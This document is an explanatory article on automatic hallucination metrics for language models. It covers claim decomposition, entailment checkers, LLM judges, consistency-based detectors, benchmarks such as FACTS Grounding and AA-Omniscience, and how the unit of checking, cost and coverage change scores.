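# Limitations of LLM hallucination metrics: explainability, claim coverage and computational cost

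## What hallucination metrics do and what they are faulted for

In research on language models, a hallucination is content in a response that the relevant evidence contradicts or does not support. A hallucination metric is an automatic method for detecting such content or estimating how much of it a response contains. Developers use these metrics to compare models, to check whether a product change has made answers less reliable, and sometimes to screen answers before users read them. Researchers still treat human labels as the standard, but checking thousands of responses against their sources by hand is too slow for everyday use. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024), in an edition that runs to July 2025, reviewed 105 automatic methods, 77.1% of which specifically target large language models (LLMs).

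"Relevant evidence" can mean the source text that the model received, such as an article to summarise, or evidence about the world, such as web pages. A response that agrees with the source text is *faithful*, and one that agrees with evidence about the world is *factual*. Qi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a news text that misnames a Taylor Swift album as "1988 (Taylor's Version)", when the real title has 1989. A summary that repeats 1988 is faithful but not factual, so a metric that compares responses with the web will flag it and a metric that compares them with the source will not. The results are reversed for a summary that corrects the year. Both metrics are working as designed, so readers need to know which kind of evidence a hallucination score is based on.

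### An example with seven claims

Suppose a model receives this short text about an invented clinic:

> Harbour Clinic opened in 2011. It has 40 beds. Dr Lena Ortiz has run it since 2019. It treated 9,200 patients in 2023.

A user asks for a description of the clinic, and the model responds:

Harbour Clinic opened in 2011, and Dr Lena Ortiz has run it since 2016. It has 40 beds and treated 9,200 patients in 2023 because she doubled the staff.

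A claim is a statement from a response that a reader could check by itself. This response contains seven.

| | Claim | Evidence in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harbour Clinic opened in 2011. | Opening year 2011 | Supported |
| 2 | Dr Lena Ortiz runs Harbour Clinic. | Ortiz in charge since 2019 | Supported |
| 3 | Dr Lena Ortiz has led Harbour Clinic since 2016. | Ortiz in charge since 2019 | Contradicted |
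| 4 | Harbour Clinic has 40 beds. | 40 beds | Supported |
| 5 | Harbour Clinic treated 9,200 patients in 2023. | 9,200 patients in 2023 | Supported |
| 6 | Dr Lena Ortiz doubled the staff. | None | Unsupported |
| 7 | Harbour Clinic treated 9,200 patients in 2023 because Dr Lena Ortiz doubled the staff. | None | Unsupported |

Claims 3, 6 and 7 are all hallucinations, but a reader would deal with them differently. A reader with the source can correct the 2016 date. The source doesn't mention staffing, so Ortiz may well have doubled the staff, and a factuality metric with access to the clinic's annual report might score that claim as true. The causal claim would still need a separate check, because the staff could have doubled and the patient count could be right without the extra staff having led to that count.

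The total of seven depends partly on how the response is divided into claims. Someone who treated "Dr Lena Ortiz has led Harbour Clinic since 2016" as already covering claim 2 would count six claims, three of them supported, and would give the same response a lower score.

### From response to score

Metrics that rely on evidence have up to four steps: selecting the content to check, finding evidence for it, reaching a verdict, and combining the verdicts into a score.

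The selected content may be the whole response, each sentence, or each claim. Splitting a response into claims is called *decomposition*. It usually requires some rewriting, since nobody can check "She has led it since 2016" without knowing who "she" is and what "it" is. Rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning outside the response is called *decontextualization*. A simple example is replacing the pronouns in that sentence with "Dr Lena Ortiz" and "Harbour Clinic".

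A faithfulness metric uses the source as its evidence. A factuality metric must retrieve evidence from an encyclopedia or through a search engine, and a poor search can make a true claim look unsupported. Qi and colleagues also describe "reference-free" methods, which use the model's internal states or the consistency of its answers instead of outside evidence. These methods can detect signs that a model is unsure, but they cannot show that a particular sentence in a source contradicts the response.

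Two kinds of tool usually supply the verdict. The first is an *entailment model*, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. In hallucination detection, the premise is the evidence and the hypothesis is the claim or the response. The classic task has three labels. In the clinic example, the source entails the claim about 40 beds, contradicts the claim about 2016, and is neutral on the doubled staff. Many hallucination detectors merge the last two labels and return a single probability. *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which proposes checking a response through a graph of its contents, uses such detectors and flags a claim when the probability of a hallucination is above 0.5.

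The other tool is an *LLM judge*, a language model that receives the evidence, the response or claim, and instructions for assessing it. A judge can apply any criteria the user writes into the prompt and return a written reason with its label. Sansford and colleagues object that a judge's scores are harder to interpret as probabilities than an entailment model's, and that converting them to a yes or no often takes a further step. For example, if a judge gives the clinic response three out of five for consistency, someone still has to decide whether three is a pass.

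The last step can change the result even when every verdict stays the same. Under an all-or-nothing rule, one failed claim makes the whole response unfaithful, so the clinic response fails. The main alternative is to report the share of claims that passed.

### Why word overlap was not enough

Older metrics omit most of these steps. ROUGE, designed to judge summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. BLEU, from machine translation, works similarly. Sansford and colleagues cite earlier studies in which both did poorly at detecting factual inconsistency, and a small calculation shows why.

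A false sentence can have a higher word overlap with the reference than a faithful one. If the reference is the source sentence "Dr Lena Ortiz has run it since 2019", a copy that changes 2019 to 2016 still matches seven of the eight words, an overlap of 88%. The faithful paraphrase "Ortiz took charge of the clinic in 2019" shares only "Ortiz" and "2019" with the reference, an overlap of 25%.

Later metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of words in context, so they handle paraphrase better. But they still measure similarity, and a sentence with the wrong year is very similar to the correct version. Detecting hallucinations requires testing whether the claim follows from the evidence, and entailment models came closer to doing that.

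### Scoring responses and scoring metrics

The usual claim-level score for a response is its *precision*:

precision = supported claims ÷ checked claims

For the clinic response this is 4 ÷ 7, or 57%. The denominator contains only the claims that the metric checked. If the metric overlooked the doubled staff and the causal link, precision would be 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, with no improvement in the response. A second quantity, *claim coverage*, exposes the gap:

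claim coverage = checked claims ÷ checkable claims in the response

Here it would be 5 ÷ 7, or 71%. Neither number reflects source content that the response left out, which a separate metric called source recall measures.

Precision and coverage describe what happened to one response. To find out whether a metric is any good, researchers run it on many responses that people have already labelled and compare the verdicts. Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, misleads when one label is much more common than the other. Imagine 100 summaries of which 90 are faithful. A useless metric that passes all of them scores 90%. A metric that passes 72 of the 90 faithful summaries and flags 8 of the 10 unfaithful ones scores only 80%. *Balanced accuracy* gives both groups equal weight:

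balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported cases passed ÷ all supported cases + unsupported cases flagged ÷ all unsupported cases)

Under balanced accuracy, the useless metric scores 50%, the same as chance, and the other still scores 80%. Sansford and colleagues report balanced accuracy because one of their test sets has many more examples of one class than the other.

Balanced accuracy has its own limitation when the labels apply to whole responses, because a metric can score highly even if its verdicts rest on the wrong claims. For example, a metric that flagged the clinic response because it wrongly judged the number of beds to be unsupported would still be counted as correct, since the response does contain a hallucination elsewhere.

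### Hallucination rates from short questions

Some of the most widely quoted hallucination rates of 2026 come from a much simpler kind of test. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, publishes a rate from its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the design. Each question calls for a short, exact answer such as a date, a name or a number. The model gets no documents and no tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. An LLM judge then compares the answer with a reference answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place: "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of not knowing counts as not attempted. The rate is then:

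hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often its answers are wrong.

The current version of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000, and according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates on the firm's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, which means it abstained or gave a partial answer on 92% of the questions it did not get right. The rate does not measure how many questions a model got right.

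Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. In the 2025 paper, the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. If that rule still holds, the model answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, the share of incorrect answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, is then roughly 57%. Both 12% and 57% would be fair descriptions of the same performance.

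Published rates for a single model can differ even more. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and a few hours later 2%. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for the model at maximum effort on the older question set. Differences this large almost certainly reflect different questions or denominators.

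Claim coverage is hardly an issue in a test like this, because an answer of "24.8" contains only one claim and the judge has nothing else to check. It matters more for long documents. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, in which AI agents produce legal work and graders check every document against the source files. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. If the graders miss a false statement, work that should get no credit could pass.

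### Three complaints and how to test them

Sansford and colleagues motivate their graph method with three complaints about the metrics of 2024. They write that existing methods do a poor job of explaining their decisions, do not systematically check everything a response contains, and often need too much computation for everyday use. Their experiments test how well metrics classify summaries and help correct them, but do not count missed claims or time the competing methods. The complaint about explanation mainly applies to metrics that give the whole response one score, since the same paper credits methods that check a response fact by fact with locating hallucinations precisely.

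It helps to restate each complaint as a question that an experiment could answer.

A metric is explainable if a reader can see why it gave a particular result. A reader can't find the wrong date in the clinic response from a score of 0.57, but can from an output that shows claim 3 beside the source sentence about 2019. Researchers could test explainability by giving the output to people who have not seen the human labels and recording how often and how quickly they find the real error.

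Claim coverage is the share of a response's claims that the metric examined. Measuring it requires a list of those claims drawn up independently of the metric. Careful annotators can disagree about the list, as they could over whether the clinic example contains six or seven claims, so a coverage figure depends on the rules for counting claims.

The computational cost of checking can be measured in model calls, tokens (the pieces of words by which providers bill), seconds and money. A single judge can assess the clinic response in one call. A simple claim-by-claim method would use one call to split the response into claims and seven more to check them, and each of those seven would include the source again. The difference is trivial for a four-sentence source, but for a long contract and two hundred claims it may determine whether anyone runs the check. Cost figures also need to be reported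 with coverage figures, because checking fewer claims always saves money.

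## The case for one score for the whole response

The simplest hallucination metric takes the source and the complete response and returns one result, either a number or a label such as "inconsistent". It doesn't require splitting the response into claims or rewriting any of it. Supporters of this design can argue that splitting a text sometimes removes the error it contained.

Suppose a model writes this about Harbour Clinic: "Dr Lena Ortiz took charge in 2019, and then the clinic opened." The sentence is false because the clinic opened eight years before Ortiz took charge. If a program splits it into "Dr Lena Ortiz took charge in 2019" and "Harbour Clinic opened", the source supports both claims, because neither includes the words "and then", which contained the error. A better program would list the order of events as a further claim, but a checker that receives the whole sentence can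 catch the error without it.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. If a response mentions two women, a model that replaces "she" with a name may choose the wrong name, and the metric then checks a claim the response never made. A checker that sees the full response can use the surrounding sentences to work out who "she" is.

A single pass is also cheap: one model call for the clinic response, against eight for the claim-by-claim method.

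All of this depends on a checker being able to detect one hallucinated clause in a long text while giving the whole text a single score. Early checkers were not good at this.

### Entailment models and long texts

An entailment model can score a response in one step, with the whole source as the premise and the whole response as the hypothesis. The probability of entailment is the score.

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier studies in which entailment models did poorly at checking summaries. In one, an off-the-shelf model sorted summaries into consistent and inconsistent with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. In the other, choosing summaries by their entailment scores led to more errors.

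Laban and colleagues blamed a mismatch in length. Entailment models were trained mostly on pairs of single sentences, and in pilot experiments they failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. The models could also fail on short texts. In the paper's main example, a four-sentence document has a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is unsupported. A competitive entailment model that was given both texts whole put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

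SummaC instead compares every document sentence with every summary sentence. For the same example, the entailment probabilities were:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
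| **Highest in column** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest probability in each column, which represents the document's best support for that summary sentence. It then averages the three probabilities: (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the score would be 0.985.

Averaging makes a single error harder to see as the response gets longer. A summary with nine sentences scoring 0.98 and one scoring 0.04 would average 0.89, and could easily pass a threshold that the three-sentence summary failed. Laban and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each dataset, but a developer with a new kind of document may not have such examples.

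Taking only the highest probability also means that one mistaken comparison can give an unsupported sentence a high score. A second version, SummaC-Conv, therefore uses every probability in the column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges and applies learned weights to turn those counts into a score for the summary sentence. It then averages the sentence scores as before. It has so few weights that 10,000 artificial examples were enough to train it.

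On six datasets of news summaries, SummaC-Conv reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% and the simpler version 72.1%. The best earlier method, QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers from the two texts, reached 69.4%. An entailment model applied to whole texts reached only 61.3% but was by far the fastest, processing 6,200 documents a minute on one graphics processor (GPU), compared with about 430 for SummaC and 23 for QuestEval.

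SummaC produces one score, but only by splitting both texts into sentences. A further experiment in the paper suggests that splitting helped partly because of how the entailment model was trained. With a model trained only on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, comparing sentence pairs instead of whole texts raised the balanced accuracy of SummaC's simpler version from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a collection of claims paired with Wikipedia evidence, both methods scored 72.1%. The simpler version's best result, 73.1%, came from checking each summary sentence against the whole document.

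Keeping the document whole helps when checking a sentence that combines facts from different parts of the source. "Harbour Clinic has 40 beds and treated 9,200 patients in 2023" is faithful, but the source gives the two facts in separate sentences. No single source sentence entails it, so a method that compares sentence pairs may flag it. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this risk for summaries that merge several sentences into one.

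### Small checkers trained for the job

Other developers trained models specifically to compare a response with a document. Honovich and colleagues trained an entailment model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for TRUE, their 2022 study of factual consistency metrics. The company Vectara released HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, which scores a summary against its source from 0 to 1. Vectara has used it to rank language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. Sansford and colleagues later combined such entailment models with triples in their graph method.

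Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) argued in *MiniCheck* that such checkers had too little training on hard cases. A sentence from a language model often contains several facts, and the evidence for one fact may be spread over several sentences of the document. Existing training data rarely had either feature, so Tang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to help create data that did.

One of their two methods starts from a claim that a person wrote. A language model lists the facts in the claim, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For the fact that Ortiz was running Harbour Clinic in 2021, the pair might be one sentence about her taking charge in 2019 and another about her still being there in 2023. GPT-4 then writes a document around all the pairs. To make an unsupported example, it writes the document again with one sentence of a pair missing. The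 two documents are nearly identical, but only one supports the claim, so a checker can't learn to judge support by how closely a document resembles the claim.

The other method starts from a real document. GPT-4 summarises each third of the document in one sentence. The researchers then delete sentences from that third one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. Together the two methods produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 difficult examples from an existing entailment dataset and trained a 770-million-parameter model on all 35,000.

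MiniCheck assesses one sentence of a response at a time against a document, without splitting the sentence into smaller claims. Tang and colleagues tested it on about 13,000 human-labelled cases from ten datasets:

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | $4.75 |
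| SummaC, simpler version | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| TRUE's entailment model | 61.0% | $7.39 |

MiniCheck scored within one point of GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the price. The cost estimate assumes GPUs rented at $0.80 an hour, so the full test took about 18 minutes of GPU time. TRUE's model is 14 times larger than MiniCheck but did much worse, so training mattered more than size.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by specialists, the small checker MiniCheck roughly matched GPT-4 (59.0% against 59.2%), but both scores are poor, since chance is 50%. No checker got above 60%.

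The same paper offers some support for leaving sentences intact. Checking the facts in each sentence separately raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points while doubling the cost to $212, and it lowered MiniCheck's accuracy by 1.4 points. But this evidence is only about sentences. A forty-sentence report still needs forty MiniCheck verdicts, and somebody has to decide how to combine them.

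These results are from 2024. GPT-4 is far behind the strongest models of 2026, so a near-tie with it is weak evidence of how a small checker would compare with a current judge. The price ratio also depended on what OpenAI charged at the time. The training method could narrow the gap again, because it uses a large model to write the training examples, and Tang and colleagues expected those examples to improve as large models did.

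### LLM judges and FACTS Grounding

A large model can read a long document, the user's request and the full response together, which comes closer to the ideal of a verdict with full context. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark works this way. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 1,719 prompts, each containing a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about it, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The model being tested writes a long response, and LLM judges then compare that response with the document.

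The judges apply an all-or-nothing rule, which ignores claims that need no support. The number of claims in a response doesn't affect the score, so nobody has to settle whether the clinic response contains six or seven claims.

The original version used three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge's score for a model was the percentage of responses it labelled accurate, and the benchmark averaged the three percentages. A response that two judges accepted and one rejected in effect earned two thirds of a point. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models tend to favour their own work, and in this benchmark they rated it 3.23% higher on average.

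A model could still score well by writing very little. If asked why a company's revenue fell, it might answer that the company "faced challenges in Q3". The document supports this, but the answer does not explain the fall. The judges therefore also assess whether the response addresses the request. If all three decide that it does not, the response counts as inaccurate. This filter lowered the tested models' scores by 1% to 5%.

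Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for the judges and compared the results with human labels on 402 responses. When asked only for a verdict on the whole response, the three judges accepted between 73% and 95% of the responses that people had labelled inaccurate. With the prompts the researchers chose, which made each judge label the response sentence by sentence first, the judges accepted 32% to 56% of the inaccurate responses. The judges still had the advantage of seeing the whole document and response, but they needed to work through the parts to make use of it.

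Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, introduced newer judges in December 2025. The benchmark now uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 with a revised prompt. The researchers tested candidate judges on another 320 human-labelled responses, and the precision, recall and accuracy that they report imply these counts:

| Judge | Accurate responses accepted | Inaccurate responses caught | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
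|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, new prompt | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 | 71.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 | 75.9% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 249 of 252 | 10 of 68 | 80.9% | 56.8% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest plain accuracy because it accepted nearly everything and most of the responses were accurate. It caught only 10 of the 68 inaccurate ones. GPT-5 caught about two thirds of them, but it also rejected 69 responses that people considered accurate. These are 2025 models, and stronger judges now exist. Still, GPT-5 was a leading model at the time, and it misjudged roughly three in ten long responses even with the full document.

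### Scores based on disagreement

When there is no source to compare with, a developer can ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. The idea is that a model gives similar answers when it knows a fact and varied answers when it is guessing.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) applies this idea to longer text. It generates extra responses to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original response with each extra one. A sentence gets a high hallucination score if the extra responses often fail to support it, and the average of the sentence scores is the score for the whole response.

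Semantic entropy, from work by Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues, is easiest to apply to short answers. An entailment model puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so "2019" and "she started in 2019" count as one answer to a question about when Ortiz took charge. In its simplest form the score is then:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose a model answers the question about Ortiz ten times, with six answers meaning 2019, three meaning 2016 and one meaning 2018. The score is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten answers mean the same year, the score is 0.

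These methods give up the advantage of a single cheap pass. If an LLM makes each of SelfCheckGPT's comparisons separately, a response with S sentences and N extra samples needs N calls to generate the samples and N × S calls to compare them:

| Extra samples | 2-sentence response | 40-sentence response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 calls | 205 calls |
| 20 | 60 calls | 820 calls |

A judge that is given a source always needs just one call. Semantic entropy compares whole answers, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers sampled. Ten answers can require up to 90 entailment checks, because each pair is checked in both directions. A small classifier can run these checks with little compute, so generating the answers usually takes more.

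A more basic problem is that agreement is not evidence of truth. If all ten answers give 2016 for Ortiz's first year, semantic entropy is 0 even though every answer is wrong. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) shows how this can happen throughout a long response. In its example, a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a biography to match. Repeated biographies closely resemble one another because they all build on the same mistake. But when asked only about the profession, the model gave varying answers. The paper's method therefore turns each claim into up to three short questions and asks them separately, which can expose the uncertainty but adds many calls.

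In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions. They reworded each question up to 30 ways and varied the instructions and sampling settings. They called an error a confabulation if the model never got the answer right and never admitted to being unsure. Seven detectors that use some form of uncertainty missed 34% of confabulations on average, and 36% of the errors that a change of wording or settings could correct, so confabulations were no harder to detect. One likely reason is that a model that is wrong every time may still give different answers, such as 2014, then 2016, then 2021.

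When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", persistent errors fell from 36% of all errors to 4%, because the models expressed uncertainty at least once on most of the questions that had produced these errors. The detectors missed 50.4% of the persistent errors that remained, although individual detectors varied widely. The models showed the least uncertainty on these errors, so measures of uncertainty had the least signal for detecting them.

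### How much of the score is length?

Even the good results for these detectors depend on how researchers decided which answers were wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) re-evaluated six detectors, including semantic entropy, on two small open models' answers to questions from three standard datasets. Earlier studies had often labelled an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE score, the word-overlap measure from the previous section, was below 0.3. The paper compared those labels with labels from an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which matched human judgements much more closely.

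The paper measures each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, fell the most. For Mistral 7B on one dataset, its AUROC dropped from 0.852 with the ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the new score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy's AUROC changed less, falling from 0.782 to 0.712 on average for Mistral and rising from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama 3.1 8B.

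Answer length explains part of the inflation. Janiak and colleagues found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE, whether or not they were correct, because most of their words could not match a short reference answer. Long answers were therefore counted as hallucinations, and any detector whose score rose with length appeared accurate. For EigenScore, one of the six detectors, the correlation with length was 0.83 for one model and 0.89 for the other.

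The researchers then tested length alone as a detector, using the judge's labels and including example answers in the prompt. For Mistral, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.713. Semantic entropy did slightly better at 0.732, and the other four detectors did worse than length. For Llama, average length reached 0.721, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.784 for perplexity. The length of a single answer, which takes almost no computation to measure, reached 0.693 for Mistral and 0.671 for Llama.

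Counting words cannot establish whether a response is true. It probably works here because a model that has the answer to a trivia question can give it in a few words, and there is little reason to expect the same of legal summaries or reports. But word count is a useful baseline, and several more complicated detectors performed worse.

Flaws in the test data can also inflate scores. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that a simple comparison of texts, with no access to the model's internal workings, got near-perfect results on widely used test sets because of how their creators had built them. When the researchers controlled for this in a study of 22 detectors and 12 open models, most established detectors performed close to chance. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and the researchers' own DRIFT, both classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Classifiers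 trained on labelled examples were therefore still useful in 2026, at least for developers with access to those activations, but people who use a closed model through a website cannot run them.

### One verdict on the clinic response

A judge that follows the FACTS rule should label the Harbour Clinic response inaccurate. The wrong date alone justifies that label, so the judge doesn't need to consider the doubled staff or the causal link. For some purposes, the label is enough. A service that shows users only fully supported answers can withhold this one, and a developer comparing two models can count how many of each model's responses the judge labels accurate.

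The label is much less helpful to an editor who wants to repair the response. It may not identify the sentence or date that caused it, so the editor may have to compare the whole response with the source again. If the editor finds the date, changes 2016 to 2019 and repeats the check, the label should still be "inconsistent" because two of the three hallucinations remain. The editor could not tell from the label that the response had improved.

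## The case for checking claim by claim

When the editor changes 2016 to 2019 in the Harbour Clinic response, claim-by-claim precision rises from 0.57 to 0.71 because the source now supports five of the seven claims instead of four. The two claims about staffing remain on the list for the editor to address.

People who favour checking claim by claim argue that most long responses are partly right and partly wrong, and that a single label hides what a reader most needs to know. The best-known evidence comes from *FActScore*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems to write short biographies and had people break the biographies into facts. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a biography with two thirds of its facts right scores zero, and so does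 one with a tenth right, although a developer choosing between the models that wrote them would want to know about the difference.

Claim-level labels also show where in a response the errors are, which a single label for the whole response cannot do. All three systems had much lower precision in the later parts of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest this is because basic facts such as nationality and profession, which are common in training data, tend to come first, and because an early error can lead to more errors later.

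### How the unit changes the score

With claims as the unit, the original clinic response has a precision of 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. With sentences as the unit, it scores 0, because each of its two sentences contains an error. But suppose the model had arranged the same content in three sentences:

Harbour Clinic opened in 2011 and has 40 beds. Dr Lena Ortiz has run it since 2016. The clinic treated 9,200 patients in 2023 because she doubled the staff.

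Now the source fully supports one sentence of three, and the score is 0.33. The model has said nothing new and corrected nothing.

| Unit | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Sentence, original version | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Sentence, three-sentence version | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Claim, with claims 2 and 3 combined | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Claim, as listed in the first section | 4 of 7 | 0.57 |

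Claims are a better unit than sentences in this respect because moving a full stop doesn't change the score. However, the score still depends on how the claims are extracted. A program that also extracted "Harbour Clinic is a clinic" would report 5 ÷ 8, or 0.63. Two claim-level scores are therefore comparable only if the same extraction method produced both lists of claims.

### FActScore and Wikipedia

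Before FActScore, researchers who scored sentences either counted a half-true one as unsupported, which ignored the true half, or labelled it "partially supported", which annotators might interpret differently. Min and colleagues instead broke sentences into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, so that each needed only a yes or no.

In the automatic version, the language model InstructGPT splits each sentence of a biography into atomic facts. For each fact, a search program selects five passages from the Wikipedia article about the person. Another language model receives the passages and the fact, followed by "True or False?". The biography's score is the share of its facts labeled true, and a model's FActScore is the average score of its biographies, excluding refusals.

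The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions, which an essay on the causes of a war would not.

To get human scores, the researchers collected biographies of 183 people. Annotators corrected InstructGPT's lists of facts, and a second group labelled each fact by consulting English Wikipedia. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

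The researchers then compared several automatic checkers with the human scores. These were the two they went on to use for other models:

| Source of the score | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Checker based on LLaMA, with a second statistical test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| Checker based on ChatGPT | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

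Both ranked the three systems correctly. The paper's abstract gives an error rate below 2%, but that figure depends on choosing the best checker for each system. No single checker came within two points of the human score for all three.

An average close to the human score can hide wrong verdicts. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts the clinic claim about 2016 and wrongly rejects the one about 40 beds. Its score is still the correct 4 ÷ 7, but an editor relying on it would try to fix the number of beds. Min and colleagues tested for this by measuring how well each checker identified the facts that people had labelled unsupported. They used F1, which combines the share of flagged facts that were really unsupported with the share of unsupported facts that the checker flagged. On ChatGPT's biographies, the ChatGPT-based checker had an F1 of 80.2 and the LLaMA-based one 70.5, even though the LLaMA-based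 checker's average was much closer to the human score because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections had largely cancelled out. This may not matter for ranking models, but an editor needs the individual verdicts to be right.

### SAFE and web search

FActScore's extraction step leaves pronouns in place. A fact such as "She has led it since 2016" causes little trouble when the checker already has the right Wikipedia article, but it is useless as a web search query. Wikipedia also has gaps. When Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, they found support for three.

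Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024 to check responses on a much wider range of topics. It splits each response into individual facts with a prompt adapted from FActScore's, and a language model then rewrites each fact so that it makes sense by itself. Another step discards facts irrelevant to the user's question. For each remaining fact, the model writes a Google query, reads the results, and writes further queries that can build on them. It then decides whether the results support the fact.

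For the clinic, the rewritten fact would be "Dr Lena Ortiz has led Harbour Clinic since 2016". A first search might find a recent article that names Ortiz as the director but gives no date. A second search for her appointment could then find an announcement from 2019.

Wei and colleagues validated SAFE on about 16,000 facts from the FActScore biographies, and its verdicts matched the human labels 72% of the time. They then examined 100 of the disagreements and concluded that SAFE was right in 76. The human annotators had judged the facts by Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so some disagreements must have come from the difference in evidence rather than annotator error. The test covered only biographies, although Wei and colleagues used SAFE on 38 topics.

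### VeriScore and claims that nobody can check

FActScore and SAFE treat everything in a response as a fact to verify, which works poorly for ordinary answers. If the clinic response ended with "You will feel at home there," no source could confirm it, and a metric that extracted it would lower the score from 4 ÷ 7 to 4 ÷ 8. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE extracted statements such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place."

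VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, skipping advice, opinions and fiction. Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a description of a single event or state, with whatever details, such as time and place, are needed to identify it. The extraction model processes the response one sentence at a time. It also receives up to three earlier sentences and one later one, so it can replace pronouns during extraction, without SAFE's separate rewriting step.

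Each claim then serves as a Google query. A language model compares the claim with the titles and short extracts of up to ten search results. It labels the claim supported if the results support every part of it, and unsupported otherwise. For the final score, Song and colleagues adopted SAFE's F1@K, which combines precision with a measure of how many supported claims the response contains.

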